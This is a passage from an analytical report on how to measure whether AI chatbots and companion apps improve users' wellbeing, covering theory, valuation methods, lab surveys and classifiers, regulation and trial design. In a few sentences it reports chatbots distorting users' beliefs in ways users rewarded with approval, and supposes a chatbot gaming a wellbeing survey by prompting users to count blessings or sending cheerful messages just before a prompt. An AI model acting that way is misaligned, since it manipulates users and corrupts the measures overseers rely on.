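Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a related view, the capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A capability measure for an AI assistant might record whether users could still do their jobs without the assistant, or whether they could see friends if they wanted to.

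For anyone who thinks wellbeing includes objective goods, a sense of meaning is only a partial guide, because it can rest on a false belief. When evaluating an AI tutor, they would also want to see how well pupils do without it.

Critics call the capability approach paternalistic because somebody has to decide that a friendship with a person counts and a bond with a chatbot doesn't. A contented recluse may reasonably resent strangers giving their life a lower score. Defenders answer that the approach protects opportunities and leaves people to choose among them. A recluse who could easily see friends, but prefers to spend the evening with a chatbot, has lost none of those opportunities. This answer is weaker if years with the chatbot have left the recluse unable to hold a conversation with anyone else, although concern is then less obviously paternalistic.

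The charge also applies more widely than critics tend to admit. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues argue in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (2023) that most proposals for wellbeing policy share the "social planner perspective" of conventional economic policy, in which an imagined official picks a measure of welfare and looks for the policies that raise it most. A company that maximises its users' life satisfaction has also chosen a goal for them, even though users rate their own satisfaction.

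### What people choose

Economists usually take people's choices as the best guide to what is good for them. If a user would need at least £80 to give up an assistant for a month, a month's use is presumably worth about that much to them. This amount, called willingness to accept, reflects whatever the user cares about, including time saved at work and idle curiosity, so nobody has to list what counts. Using it also means treating adults as competent to run their own lives.

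Habit is one difficulty. A smoker would demand a lot to go a month without cigarettes, and in the UK chatbot trial some people became sadder about leaving a chatbot even as they liked it less. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, lists a similar problem among market failures. When a product is worse for people than they realise, its market price is a poor guide to its value to society.

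Social pressure can push a valuation up or down. People may want large payments to leave a social network only because their friends are still on it. Embarrassment, by contrast, seems to lower valuations of AI companions. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) asked 1,989 Americans about versions of a chatbot that differed in purpose, price and other features. Interest was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the chatbot free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, perhaps because embarrassment still put people off. People also thought others were more interested than they were themselves, and this gap was widest for the least respectable uses. Ash and colleagues used such patterns to estimate how much interest people were hiding. A free romantic companion appeared to benefit users only after they corrected for this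 hidden interest.

Defenders of preferences reply that we should count only the choices people would make if they were well informed and free from pressure. This is a good philosophical answer, but in practice an analyst has to estimate those choices instead of observing the ones people made. The romantic companion example shows that this estimate can determine whether a product looks good or bad.

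Preferences and life satisfaction can give different values for the same harm, even one as ordinary as a flooded home. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* describes a study for Anglian Water that valued the harm from a sewer flooding a home. Estimates based on life satisfaction came to about £145,000 per property, while a survey of what people would pay gave £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that one reason may be that the first figure used floods customers had lived through, whereas the survey asked about reducing the risk of a hypothetical one. People who have never used an AI companion are in much the same position as the survey respondents, because they too would be valuing something hypothetical.

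### How people trade the measures off

None of these theories is generally accepted, so evaluators might ask people how much of one kind of wellbeing they would give up for another. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) came close to this in *Would you choose to be happy?*, which asked nearly 13,000 British and American adults to choose between pairs of lives. In each pair, one life was better for happiness, life satisfaction or feeling that what one does is worthwhile, and the other was better for income, health, family, career or education. For example, people might choose between feeling satisfied without enough money to get by and having enough money but feeling dissatisfied.

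About 60% of answers favoured the life with more wellbeing, but the share varied widely with the alternative. Among British respondents, 77% chose life satisfaction over a successful career, but only 31% chose it over good health.

The kind of wellbeing mattered less. People in Britain were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the life with more wellbeing when the question was about happiness instead of life satisfaction, and people in the United States were 5 points more likely. When the question was about worthwhile activities, people were 3 to 4 points less likely to choose that life than when it was about life satisfaction. Adler and colleagues also described the lives in more detail. One was a healthy grump who rates his happiness at 4, and another was a cheerful man with a chronic disease who rates his at 8. With these descriptions, happiness still came first, but worthwhile activities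 moved 2 to 3 points ahead of life satisfaction.

This is modest evidence for giving affect some extra weight. It doesn't show how much weight each measure should get, because people never had to choose between happiness and life satisfaction, and the lives differed far more than any two groups in a chatbot trial would.

In a 2012 study that Adler and colleagues describe, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their colleagues gave people choices such as one between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. They asked people which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time. People may simply expect to be happier with whatever they already want, so the match isn't necessarily strong support for wellbeing measures.

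In a 2014 survey, people chose between options that differed on several of 136 aspects of life, such as health and freedom. Life satisfaction and having a meaningful life both ranked well above feeling happy, the reverse of what Adler and colleagues found for affect.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used a more precise method. People rated many aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to their own ratings. Someone who is indifferent between four more points on one aspect and eight more on another values each point of the first twice as much. In the paper's first version, with 3,358 respondents, life satisfaction was worth about twice as much as the average aspect, while aspects related to family, financial security and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average. Family, money and health still rank first in the revised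 version, with 896 respondents, although Benjamin and colleagues now describe happiness, life satisfaction and meaning as "all important".

The questions probably understate the importance of life satisfaction, because respondents had to hold every other aspect of their lives fixed. If family, money and health stay the same, extra satisfaction is little more than a pleasant opinion of one's life. In real life, people's satisfaction often rises because those other things have improved.

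Weights also depend on who provides them. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) found that happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people to choose healthy ones. Weights taken from the general public might therefore not reflect the preferences of a companion app's lonely users. If an evaluator asked the users instead, a product that made them happier could also lead them to give happiness more weight, which would raise the product's score. Separate weights for young and old, or for men and women, wouldn't help much, since Benjamin and colleagues found that preferences varied far more within such groups than between them.

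### Four rules for a verdict

An evaluator who has to approve or reject a product needs a rule for handling conflicting results. The simplest is to pick one measure, such as life satisfaction, and base the decision on it. If the evaluator picks it before the trial, nobody can switch to a more flattering measure afterwards. But a product could then make users feel much worse day to day without affecting the decision, as long as their life satisfaction did not fall.

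A weighted index lets a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another:

index = (weight on affect × effect on affect) + (weight on satisfaction × effect on satisfaction) + (weight on meaning × effect on meaning)

In an index that combines the measures, the weights add up to 1, and making them equal is as much a judgement as any other choice. If people already consider their moods when they rate their lives, an index that adds affect to life satisfaction counts some of the same mood twice. Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues (2024), in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*, list incorrect aggregation among the risks of making wellbeing policy without a theory of what the numbers represent.

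Another option is to approve a product only if no measure falls. This avoids deciding how much mood is worth a point of satisfaction, and it protects users from losing something they care about in exchange for something they don't. However, it would reject a product that greatly improved two measures and made the third slightly worse.

Chance makes this rule hard to apply. If a product has no effect, each measure is as likely to come out slightly below zero as slightly above. If the errors in the three measures are independent, the product will show no fall on any of them only one time in eight. If the errors correlate at 0.5, as they might when the same people answer every question, the chance is one in four, so most harmless products would still fail. Rejecting products only for statistically significant falls creates the opposite problem, because a company could pass by running a trial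 too small to detect any. The rule works only if the evaluator says in advance how large a fall is tolerable and the trial is big enough to rule out a larger one.

Finally, the evaluator can report all the effects side by side and leave the judgement to the decision-maker. This keeps every result visible, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, and a marketing department can quote only the measure that improved. HM Treasury's Green Book combines this approach with a summary figure. Officials rank options by their estimated value in money, but they must not treat any single metric as enough, and must also consider who gains or loses and any effects they can't value in money.

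### One example, several winners

Suppose that trials of two AI companions find these effects, in standard deviations, compared with using neither.

| | Affect | Life satisfaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Product B | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.10 |

Someone who judges by affect alone will prefer product A, while someone who judges by life satisfaction or meaning alone will prefer product B. Someone who requires that no measure fall will reject both products, because each lowers at least one.

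For an index, let *w* be the weight on affect and split the remaining weight equally between the other two measures. The scores are then:

A = 0.10*w* − 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.15*w* − 0.05

B = −0.05*w* + 0.065(1 − *w*) = 0.065 − 0.115*w*

The 0.065 is the average of B's gains in satisfaction and meaning. A scores higher than B when 0.265*w* is greater than 0.115, or when affect has more than about 43% of the weight. With a weight of one third on each measure, A scores zero and B scores about +0.027.

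The product that wins this comparison isn't necessarily better than using neither. A beats using neither only if affect carries more than a third of the weight, and B only if affect carries less than about 57%.

| Weight on affect | Better product | Is the other better than neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | B | No, A does harm |
| 33% to 43% | B | Yes |
| 43% to 57% | A | Yes |
| Above 57% | A | No, B does harm |

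The Green Book calls a figure like 43% a switching value, because the recommendation changes at that point. Switching values are useful when people disagree about weights. Two evaluators who would put 50% and 70% on affect can both recommend A without agreeing on the weight, while a third who favours equal weights can see that she disagrees with them because her weight on affect is below 43%.

The switching value of 43% assumes that the remaining weight is split equally between life satisfaction and meaning. It falls to about 35% if all the remaining weight goes to life satisfaction and rises to 50% if it all goes to meaning. It also depends on uncertain estimates of each product's effects. If A's true effect on affect were +0.07 instead of +0.10, an error that could occur even in a fairly large trial, the switching value under the equal split would rise from 43% to 49%. An evaluator whose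 preferred weight is close to the switching value shouldn't claim to know which product is better.

### The WELLBY

The best-developed version of the single-measure rule converts life satisfaction into a unit that governments can count and price. A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × number of people × length in years

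Suppose that an AI product lowers life satisfaction by an average of 0.1 point among a million users for 28 days:

0.1 × 1,000,000 × (28 ÷ 365) ≈ 7,700 WELLBYs lost

HM Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. No later value seems to have replaced it, and the Green Book of February 2026 refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and the February Green Book but did not announce an update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

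At £13,000 each, the lost WELLBYs are worth about £100 million, or £100 per user, with a range from £77 million to £123 million. Analysts working in today's money would need to adjust for inflation since 2019. The Treasury set the lower figure of £10,000 to be as consistent as possible with the official value of a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health), according to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*.

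These prices reflect what wellbeing is worth, which can be far more than it costs to produce. In one of the Treasury's hypothetical examples, a 12-week support group for patients produces one WELLBY for every £1,000 spent. At that rate, offsetting the loss would cost about £7.7 million.

The WELLBY is useful because it makes small, widespread effects visible, but it counts only life satisfaction. If the standard deviation is 2 points, Product A lowers satisfaction by 0.1 point. That fall would be easy to overlook in a product review, but a million users would lose £100 million worth of WELLBYs in 28 days. The calculation would ignore A's improvement in their mood, which is twice as large in standard deviations. Product B would gain about £60 million, with no deduction for making people's days worse.

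HM Treasury acknowledges in its guidance that moment-to-moment measures may suit brief pleasures better, such as a trip to the cinema, because these may not have a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Much chatbot use is closer to a cinema trip than to losing a job. The Treasury is also less confident in estimates of how marginal changes affect life satisfaction. Yet it has no recommended way to put a price on affect or meaning. Officials can describe such effects in words beside the monetary total, where they are easy to overlook.

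The arithmetic also assumes that a point is worth the same wherever it falls on the scale and whoever loses it. A million people who each lose 0.1 point count the same as 20,000 people who each lose 5 points, enough to take someone from a contented 7 to a miserable 2. Few people would be indifferent between a product that did the first and one that did the second. But the average effect in a trial would be the same for both, so the price would be £100 million for both.

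## What do labs and regulators measure now?

The Treasury's method can put a price on a change in life satisfaction only if someone has measured it, and chatbot companies seldom do. They mostly record what users write and how well their models reply. Lawmakers and regulators in the EU, the United States and China now ask companies about mental health or wellbeing, but let them decide how to measure it.

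### Surveys of users

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has come closest to asking users what statistics offices ask, in its survey *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese digest of the full report, the company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again six months later. It asked about life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge and relationships. The survey covers life satisfaction and competence, a part of eudaimonia, but its four headings don't include experienced affect or a sense of meaning.

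Only capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, and a quarter of them said some of their skills had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. If Anthropic had asked only about life satisfaction, it would have missed this. However, the survey had no comparison group, so Claude may not have caused the fall. Six months of news about AI doing people's jobs could also make a young programmer feel less capable.

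The follow-up could easily have missed small changes in the other measures. If the same person's answers six months apart correlate at about 0.6, a survey of 624 people will usually miss a change in the average of less than about 0.07 standard deviations.

Wellbeing had no clear relationship with how long or how often people used Claude. It was more closely related to what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning how deliberately people use AI and how much they control their use. The strongest correlation was 0.36, with self-knowledge. People who feel in charge of their lives may also feel in charge of their AI use, so these correlations don't show that using Claude more deliberately would make anyone better off.

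OpenAI has also surveyed its users, but more about ChatGPT than about their lives. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) received 4,076 responses to an 11-question pop-up survey, which mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. Their paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also covers a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, and defines "emotional well-being" as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. These are reasonable to study, but they are aspects of psychosocial health, and a reader who saw only the title might assume that the researchers had measured how happy people were.

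MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* reports that 79% of 1,025 Americans thought AI had been a positive influence on their lives overall, while about 4% thought it had been negative. The survey measured opinions about AI rather than wellbeing, and to answer accurately, people would have to know how their lives would have gone without AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Their answers could help a lab decide what to measure, but they don't measure wellbeing either.

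### Classifiers run on conversations

Labs now use language models as classifiers, which are programs that label text. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers and ran them on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which no person read. Five checked for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. If one detected its theme, more specific classifiers checked for details, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name.

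This method can cover far more people than a survey, and it finds rare behaviour that an average would hide. For example, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. But a classifier only has access to what people type or say to the chatbot. It can miss a miserable user who only asks for a recipe, and a user who writes about loneliness may have been lonely for years before opening the app.

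Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations used Claude to label chats in which people sought support, advice or companionship. These chats made up 2.9% of the total, and users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end. This shift is a rough measure of affect during the session. The company cautioned that it couldn't infer lasting emotional benefits from the words people used in a single conversation. Anthropic also had human raters check some of Claude's labels on conversations that users had chosen to share. Such checks can show that Claude's labels largely match human judgments, but not that either accurately reflects how the user felt.

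OpenAI has used classifiers to estimate how many people show signs of crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with over 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added together.

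OpenAI warns that such estimates are sensitive to how it measures them. Suppose that 700 people in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else:

correctly flagged = 700 × 0.9 = 630

wrongly flagged = 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999

The classifier would flag about 1,630 people, more than twice the true number, so most of the flags would be wrong. Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many were in crisis because of ChatGPT, since among so many users some would be in crisis whatever the product did.

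Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something closer to eudaimonia. They used automated ratings of 1.5 million Claude conversations to find cases where Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

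Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than usual. This supports the suspicion that approval ratings can reward replies that users would be better off without, although the classifiers mostly rated the potential for harm, not actual harm.

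The study examines something close to autonomy, but nobody asked users whether they felt free to make their own decisions. By design, it also counts the loss of a skill only if that skill helps people see the world accurately or act on their values. It could therefore miss a fall in capability like the one in Anthropic's survey.

Outside researchers have begun to get access to this kind of data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Independent access makes it harder for a company to choose only convenient questions, but it doesn't let researchers find out how users fared after the conversations.

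### Tests of model answers

Labs also test how their models reply to difficult messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests in which a language model grades replies about mental health and checks whether replies encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%. Clinicians who rated replies to conversations about mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the standard for a good reply is somewhat uncertain.

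Early tests used fixed conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced evaluations that simulate long conversations, and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results. A program plays a distressed user and adapts to the model's replies, and the score is the share of those replies that stay within policy. The new GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Neither result shows whether users felt better.

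"Flourishing" benchmarks go further and score answers for their contribution to a good life. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, put 1,229 questions to 28 models. Some had correct answers, including questions from professional licensing exams. Others asked for advice on realistic situations, which language models playing experts then graded. The benchmark covers seven areas: character, relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning, health, finances, and faith. It combines them with a geometric mean:

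overall score = (score 1 × score 2 × … × score 7)^(1/7)

Using a geometric mean penalises a model for doing badly in one area. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of about 71 but a geometric mean of about 66. The best model scored 72 out of 100.

This calculation doesn't include any measure of users' wellbeing. A grader can check whether an answer advises a lonely person to ring a friend, but not whether the person does, whether they would have rung anyway, or whether they now ask the chatbot every night instead. In the UBC trial, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a grader might well have preferred its messages. But only the students who texted a person became less lonely.

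The scores also depend on whose idea of flourishing the graders apply. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a version of the benchmark rebuilt around Christian beliefs, and notes that the original graded single replies. An answer that counts as suitably neutral about religion under one set of rules may count as evasive under the other, though its effect on the reader is the same. Because the original benchmark puts happiness and life satisfaction under one heading, it cannot show a conflict between them.

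Such benchmarks can still identify bad advice with little effort before anyone receives it. They could replace a wellbeing measure only if trials showed that people given higher-scoring models ended up better off.

### Google, Meta, Character.AI and Replika

Comparable reports from these four companies are hard to find. Google DeepMind's five-day trial of personalised chatbots examined how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) mentions that Character.AI offers parents emails about their child's behaviour on the app. It also quotes a claim by Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, that AI companions can make people happier, which is not a measurement.

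Meta has asked people about their feelings without publishing the answers. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe an internal study from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had dropped the study because the method was flawed. That criticism may well be fair, given what the small Facebook trials showed about week-long studies, but outsiders can't judge without seeing the research.

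| Lab's measure | Method | Kind of wellbeing it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 survey | Survey of users | Life satisfaction; competence |
| Phang and colleagues, pop-up | Survey of users | None; mainly views of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI and MIT, four-week trial | Randomised trial with questionnaires | None; psychosocial health |
| Anthropic, 2025 emotional conversations | Classifier | In-session affect, from wording alone |
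| OpenAI, weekly signs of distress | Classifier | None; signs of crisis or attachment |
| Sharma and colleagues | Classifier | Autonomy, indirectly |
| OpenAI, simulated users | Test of answers | None |

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was working on better ways to judge whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, not only whether they liked a reply when they read it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI gives a council of outside experts the job of helping to "define and measure well-being". A survey of ChatGPT users' life satisfaction would be a natural next step.

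### What the law requires

The broadest duty comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which is in force. Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, Article 34 requires it to assess its systemic risks every year. These risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". A standalone chatbot has this duty only if the Commission designates it.

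The Act doesn't define wellbeing or name an instrument, and the word "serious" may exclude the effects that trials most often find. A company could argue that a fall of 0.1 SD in life satisfaction wasn't serious for any one person, however many users it had. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess properly how its addictive design could harm users' wellbeing. The Commission cited signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A regulator can demand these behavioural measures from a company's records without surveying anyone.

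In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", particularly on children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so companies must describe their measures but don't have to adopt any, and a company that had never asked its users how they felt could comply by saying so.

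California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The closest the law comes to specifying a measure is requiring "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it lets operators choose the method.

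The referral count will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the company has become better at noticing them, or because the app has grown. According to AI Frontiers, an early version of the bill would also have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Lawmakers removed that provision before passing the bill.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft was for consultation and not binding. In translation, it would require providers to assess "users' emotions" and how dependent users are on the service, and to step in when they detect extreme emotions or addiction. Providers also couldn't design services with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging dependence. The draft is unusual in requiring companies to assess emotions, which is close to measuring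 in-session affect. But it doesn't specify a scale, and a provider could comply by using a classifier without asking users anything.

### Bodies that do name measures

HM Treasury tells officials to value changes in life satisfaction, measured on a 0–10 scale. This guidance binds civil servants who appraise public spending or regulation, but not companies that launch chatbots.

In 2020 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard for AI developers. It recommends a wellbeing impact assessment, in which a team works out whom its system affects, chooses indicators, collects data, improves the system and repeats the process. The indicators span twelve areas, including affect, life satisfaction, psychological wellbeing, community and work, so a team that covered all twelve would measure more than pleasure. But teams can choose the indicators that suit their product,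 so two companies could both follow the standard and publish results that aren't comparable.

The Hume Initiative sorts measures into three tiers. The first includes present feelings and mental health questionnaires, and the second includes life satisfaction and remembered feelings. Satisfaction with the product is in the third tier because smokers can be satisfied with tobacco. The Initiative also sets out how often to ask people and how many to ask. The number depends on the risk and on how many people use the product, and the table shows the minimum for a product with over a million daily users.

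| Risk | Average daily use that puts a product in this group | Measures | People sampled each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 30 minutes | 2, both from the first tier | 2,000 |
| Medium | 30 minutes to an hour | 3, at least two from the first tier | 5,000 |
| High | Over an hour | 4, at least two from the first tier | 10,000 |

A product used for only a few minutes a day moves up if its purpose is riskier. At this size, companies must also publish anonymised results, and the initiative wants them to run experiments such as A/B tests before launch. A company that followed these rules would publish far more about its users than any lab does now.

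The tiers allow a low-risk product to pass with two measures of present feelings and no question about life satisfaction. Even for a high-risk product, developers can choose the extra measures from the first tier. The list doesn't include a sense of meaning. Under the guidance, developers should make sure that a gain on one measure doesn't come at the expense of another, but they can't detect a decline in something they haven't measured.

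### Should rules fix the measure?

Some people would leave the choice of measure open because products differ. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a scorecard for AI systems, with measures that fit each system's purpose. A hospital choosing software to detect eye disease needs to know about missed cases and needless treatment, not whether patients find life worthwhile. A question about loneliness matters more for a companion app than for a tool that formats spreadsheets.

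Rules can also go out of date. A law that had copied the OECD's 2013 core questions would still require three affect questions that the OECD dropped from its core set in 2025. And once a measure is in the rules, companies have a reason to improve the score by any means available. An expert whom Jenkins and Nericcio interviewed considered it an advantage that developers could write numerical criteria into the function a model optimises. But if the criterion were a wellbeing survey score, a chatbot might learn to raise the score by getting users to count their blessings just before they answered.

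The case for fixing a measure is that companies will otherwise pick a flattering one. Product A, the companion app in the earlier example, raised affect but lowered life satisfaction and meaning. Its maker could publish the first result, truthfully, and never ask about the others. Luck also helps a company that tries many questionnaires. If a product has no effect and the company tests 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is:

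1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

Real wellbeing measures are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but a company with enough questionnaires could often find something to advertise.

I find the objection that a measure will become outdated the weakest. The 0–10 life satisfaction question mentions no technology, and the OECD kept it when it changed the rest of its core set. The objection that products vary is stronger, but it mainly shows that one measure isn't enough for every product. A rule could require a common question and still let companies add their own. The most serious worry is that companies will game the measure, especially if a product needs a certain score to stay on the market. This matters less if companies only have to publish the result, because they have less to gain from manipulating it.

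Regulators could also let each company choose its measures but make it register the choice before collecting any data. That would prevent a company from searching through 20 questionnaires for a good result. But the maker of the companion app could still register affect alone, and nobody could then compare that app with a rival that had registered life satisfaction.

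## How should a study be designed so that the measures can be compared?

Making companies publish all three measures would achieve little if they ran trials that were too small, or asked each question when the answer was most likely to favour the product. Suppose a company with a popular AI assistant wants to add a companion mode, which remembers what users say about their lives and messages them every evening. Its researchers want to know how the mode changes users' experienced affect, life satisfaction and sense of meaning. They have to make most of the important decisions before anyone tries it.

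### Compared with what?

Suppose people with the companion mode rate their life satisfaction at an average of 6.95 out of 10 after four weeks. The invented averages in the table show what the company would find with four different comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Its average | Apparent effect of the mode | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 7.00 | −0.05 | Are people better off with no assistant at all? |
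| The usual assistant | 6.90 | +0.05 | What would launching the mode change? |
| A less friendly version of the mode | 6.85 | +0.10 | Which version should the company launch? |
| Texting with a person | 7.10 | −0.15 | Can the mode replace human company? |

All four results would be accurate, so a marketing department could quote the third without lying. For the launch decision, the best comparison is the usual assistant, because that is what users would otherwise have. A regulator who wants to know whether AI assistants are good for people needs a comparison with the group that has no assistant. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't already use AI are becoming scarce, so researchers may increasingly have to create this group by taking AI away from existing users.

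The groups should differ only in the product. In the flattery experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people without a chatbot answered surveys only at the beginning and end, while everyone else also spent 12 sessions on personal dilemmas. Any difference between these groups could come from three weeks of thinking about dilemmas rather than from what the chatbot said. In the companion trial, everyone should answer the same surveys on the same days.

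It also matters whether participants want the product. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from the MIT and OpenAI trial, reports that emotional support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it, though it shifted people's preferences whether or not they had chosen it. The company could therefore invite users to sign up for the companion mode, give it to a random half of them and make the rest wait. The result would apply to people who want the mode, but not to people who find it switched on after an update.

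### How many people?

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With two groups of equal size, they need:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SDs)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of trials to reach that threshold. *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounded the figure to 16 so that statisticians could remember it in meetings.

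The company needs about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. It needs 6,280 per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

Detecting that a product raises one measure and lowers another takes more people than detecting a single effect. Suppose a product raises affect by 0.1 SD and lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 SD. If the errors are independent, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting each effect has only about a 64% chance of detecting both. To have an 80% chance of detecting both, it needs about a 90% chance of detecting each, which raises the required sample from about 1,570 to 2,100 people per group.

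Asking the same questions before the trial multiplies these sample sizes by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers before and after. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) examined 20 health trials and found an average correlation of 0.50, which reduces the sample by a quarter. The correlation tended to be lower when the follow-up was later, so a survey before the trial reduces the sample needed at six months by less than the sample needed at four weeks.

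Asking several times afterwards also helps. If any two answers from the same person correlate at r, and the effect is the same each time, then a trial with one survey before and k surveys after needs this share of the original sample:

share needed = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k − r²

The table applies this to an effect of 0.1 SD. It uses a correlation of 0.67 for life satisfaction, roughly what Kapteyn and colleagues found for single questions about life as a whole, and 0.45 for a question about yesterday's feelings.

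| Surveys | People per group, life satisfaction | People per group, yesterday's affect |
|---|---|---|
| One after | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| One before, one after | 870 | 1,250 |
| One before, five after | 450 | 560 |

Trials may need more participants than the last row suggests, since people who remember their previous answer may repeat it. But the formula fits some real data. With no survey beforehand and a correlation of 0.67 between measurements, it predicts that measuring five times instead of once would cut the sample by 26%. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* found an average cut of 27% in a trial of patients with rheumatic diseases, and three measurements were enough to achieve most of that.

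### Why a small trial tends to flatter

Suppose the company recruits only 150 people per group and surveys them once. Compared with the usual assistant, the companion mode improves mood just after a session by 0.4 SD but lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 SD. The trial has about a 93% chance of detecting the better mood and a 14% chance of detecting the lower satisfaction. The company would probably announce that the mode makes people feel better and has no effect on life satisfaction, although it made people less satisfied.

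If the trial's estimate for life satisfaction were zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from −0.23 to +0.23 SD. That range includes harms more than twice as large as the real one. A company that wants to claim its product does no harm should say beforehand how large a fall would matter, and show that the interval excludes a fall of that size.

### When to ask

To measure mood during use, the company should ask people to rate their mood immediately before and after a session. The first rating matters because people may open a companion app when they already feel low. The company should keep collecting these ratings throughout the study, since people's reactions to friendly chatbots changed considerably over a month in the UK trial.

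Measuring affect over the whole day requires prompting both groups at random times, whether or not they are using the assistant. Prompting them for a week before the trial and again in its fourth week would cost less and annoy people less than prompting them for a month. The company's software shouldn't have access to the prompt schedule, or it could send a cheerful message just before a prompt.

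Life satisfaction and meaning change more slowly than pleasure, so asking about them every day would add little. The company should ask about them before the trial, at four weeks and at six months. In each survey, these questions should come before any about the product. The six-month survey would show whether early effects had faded or grown.

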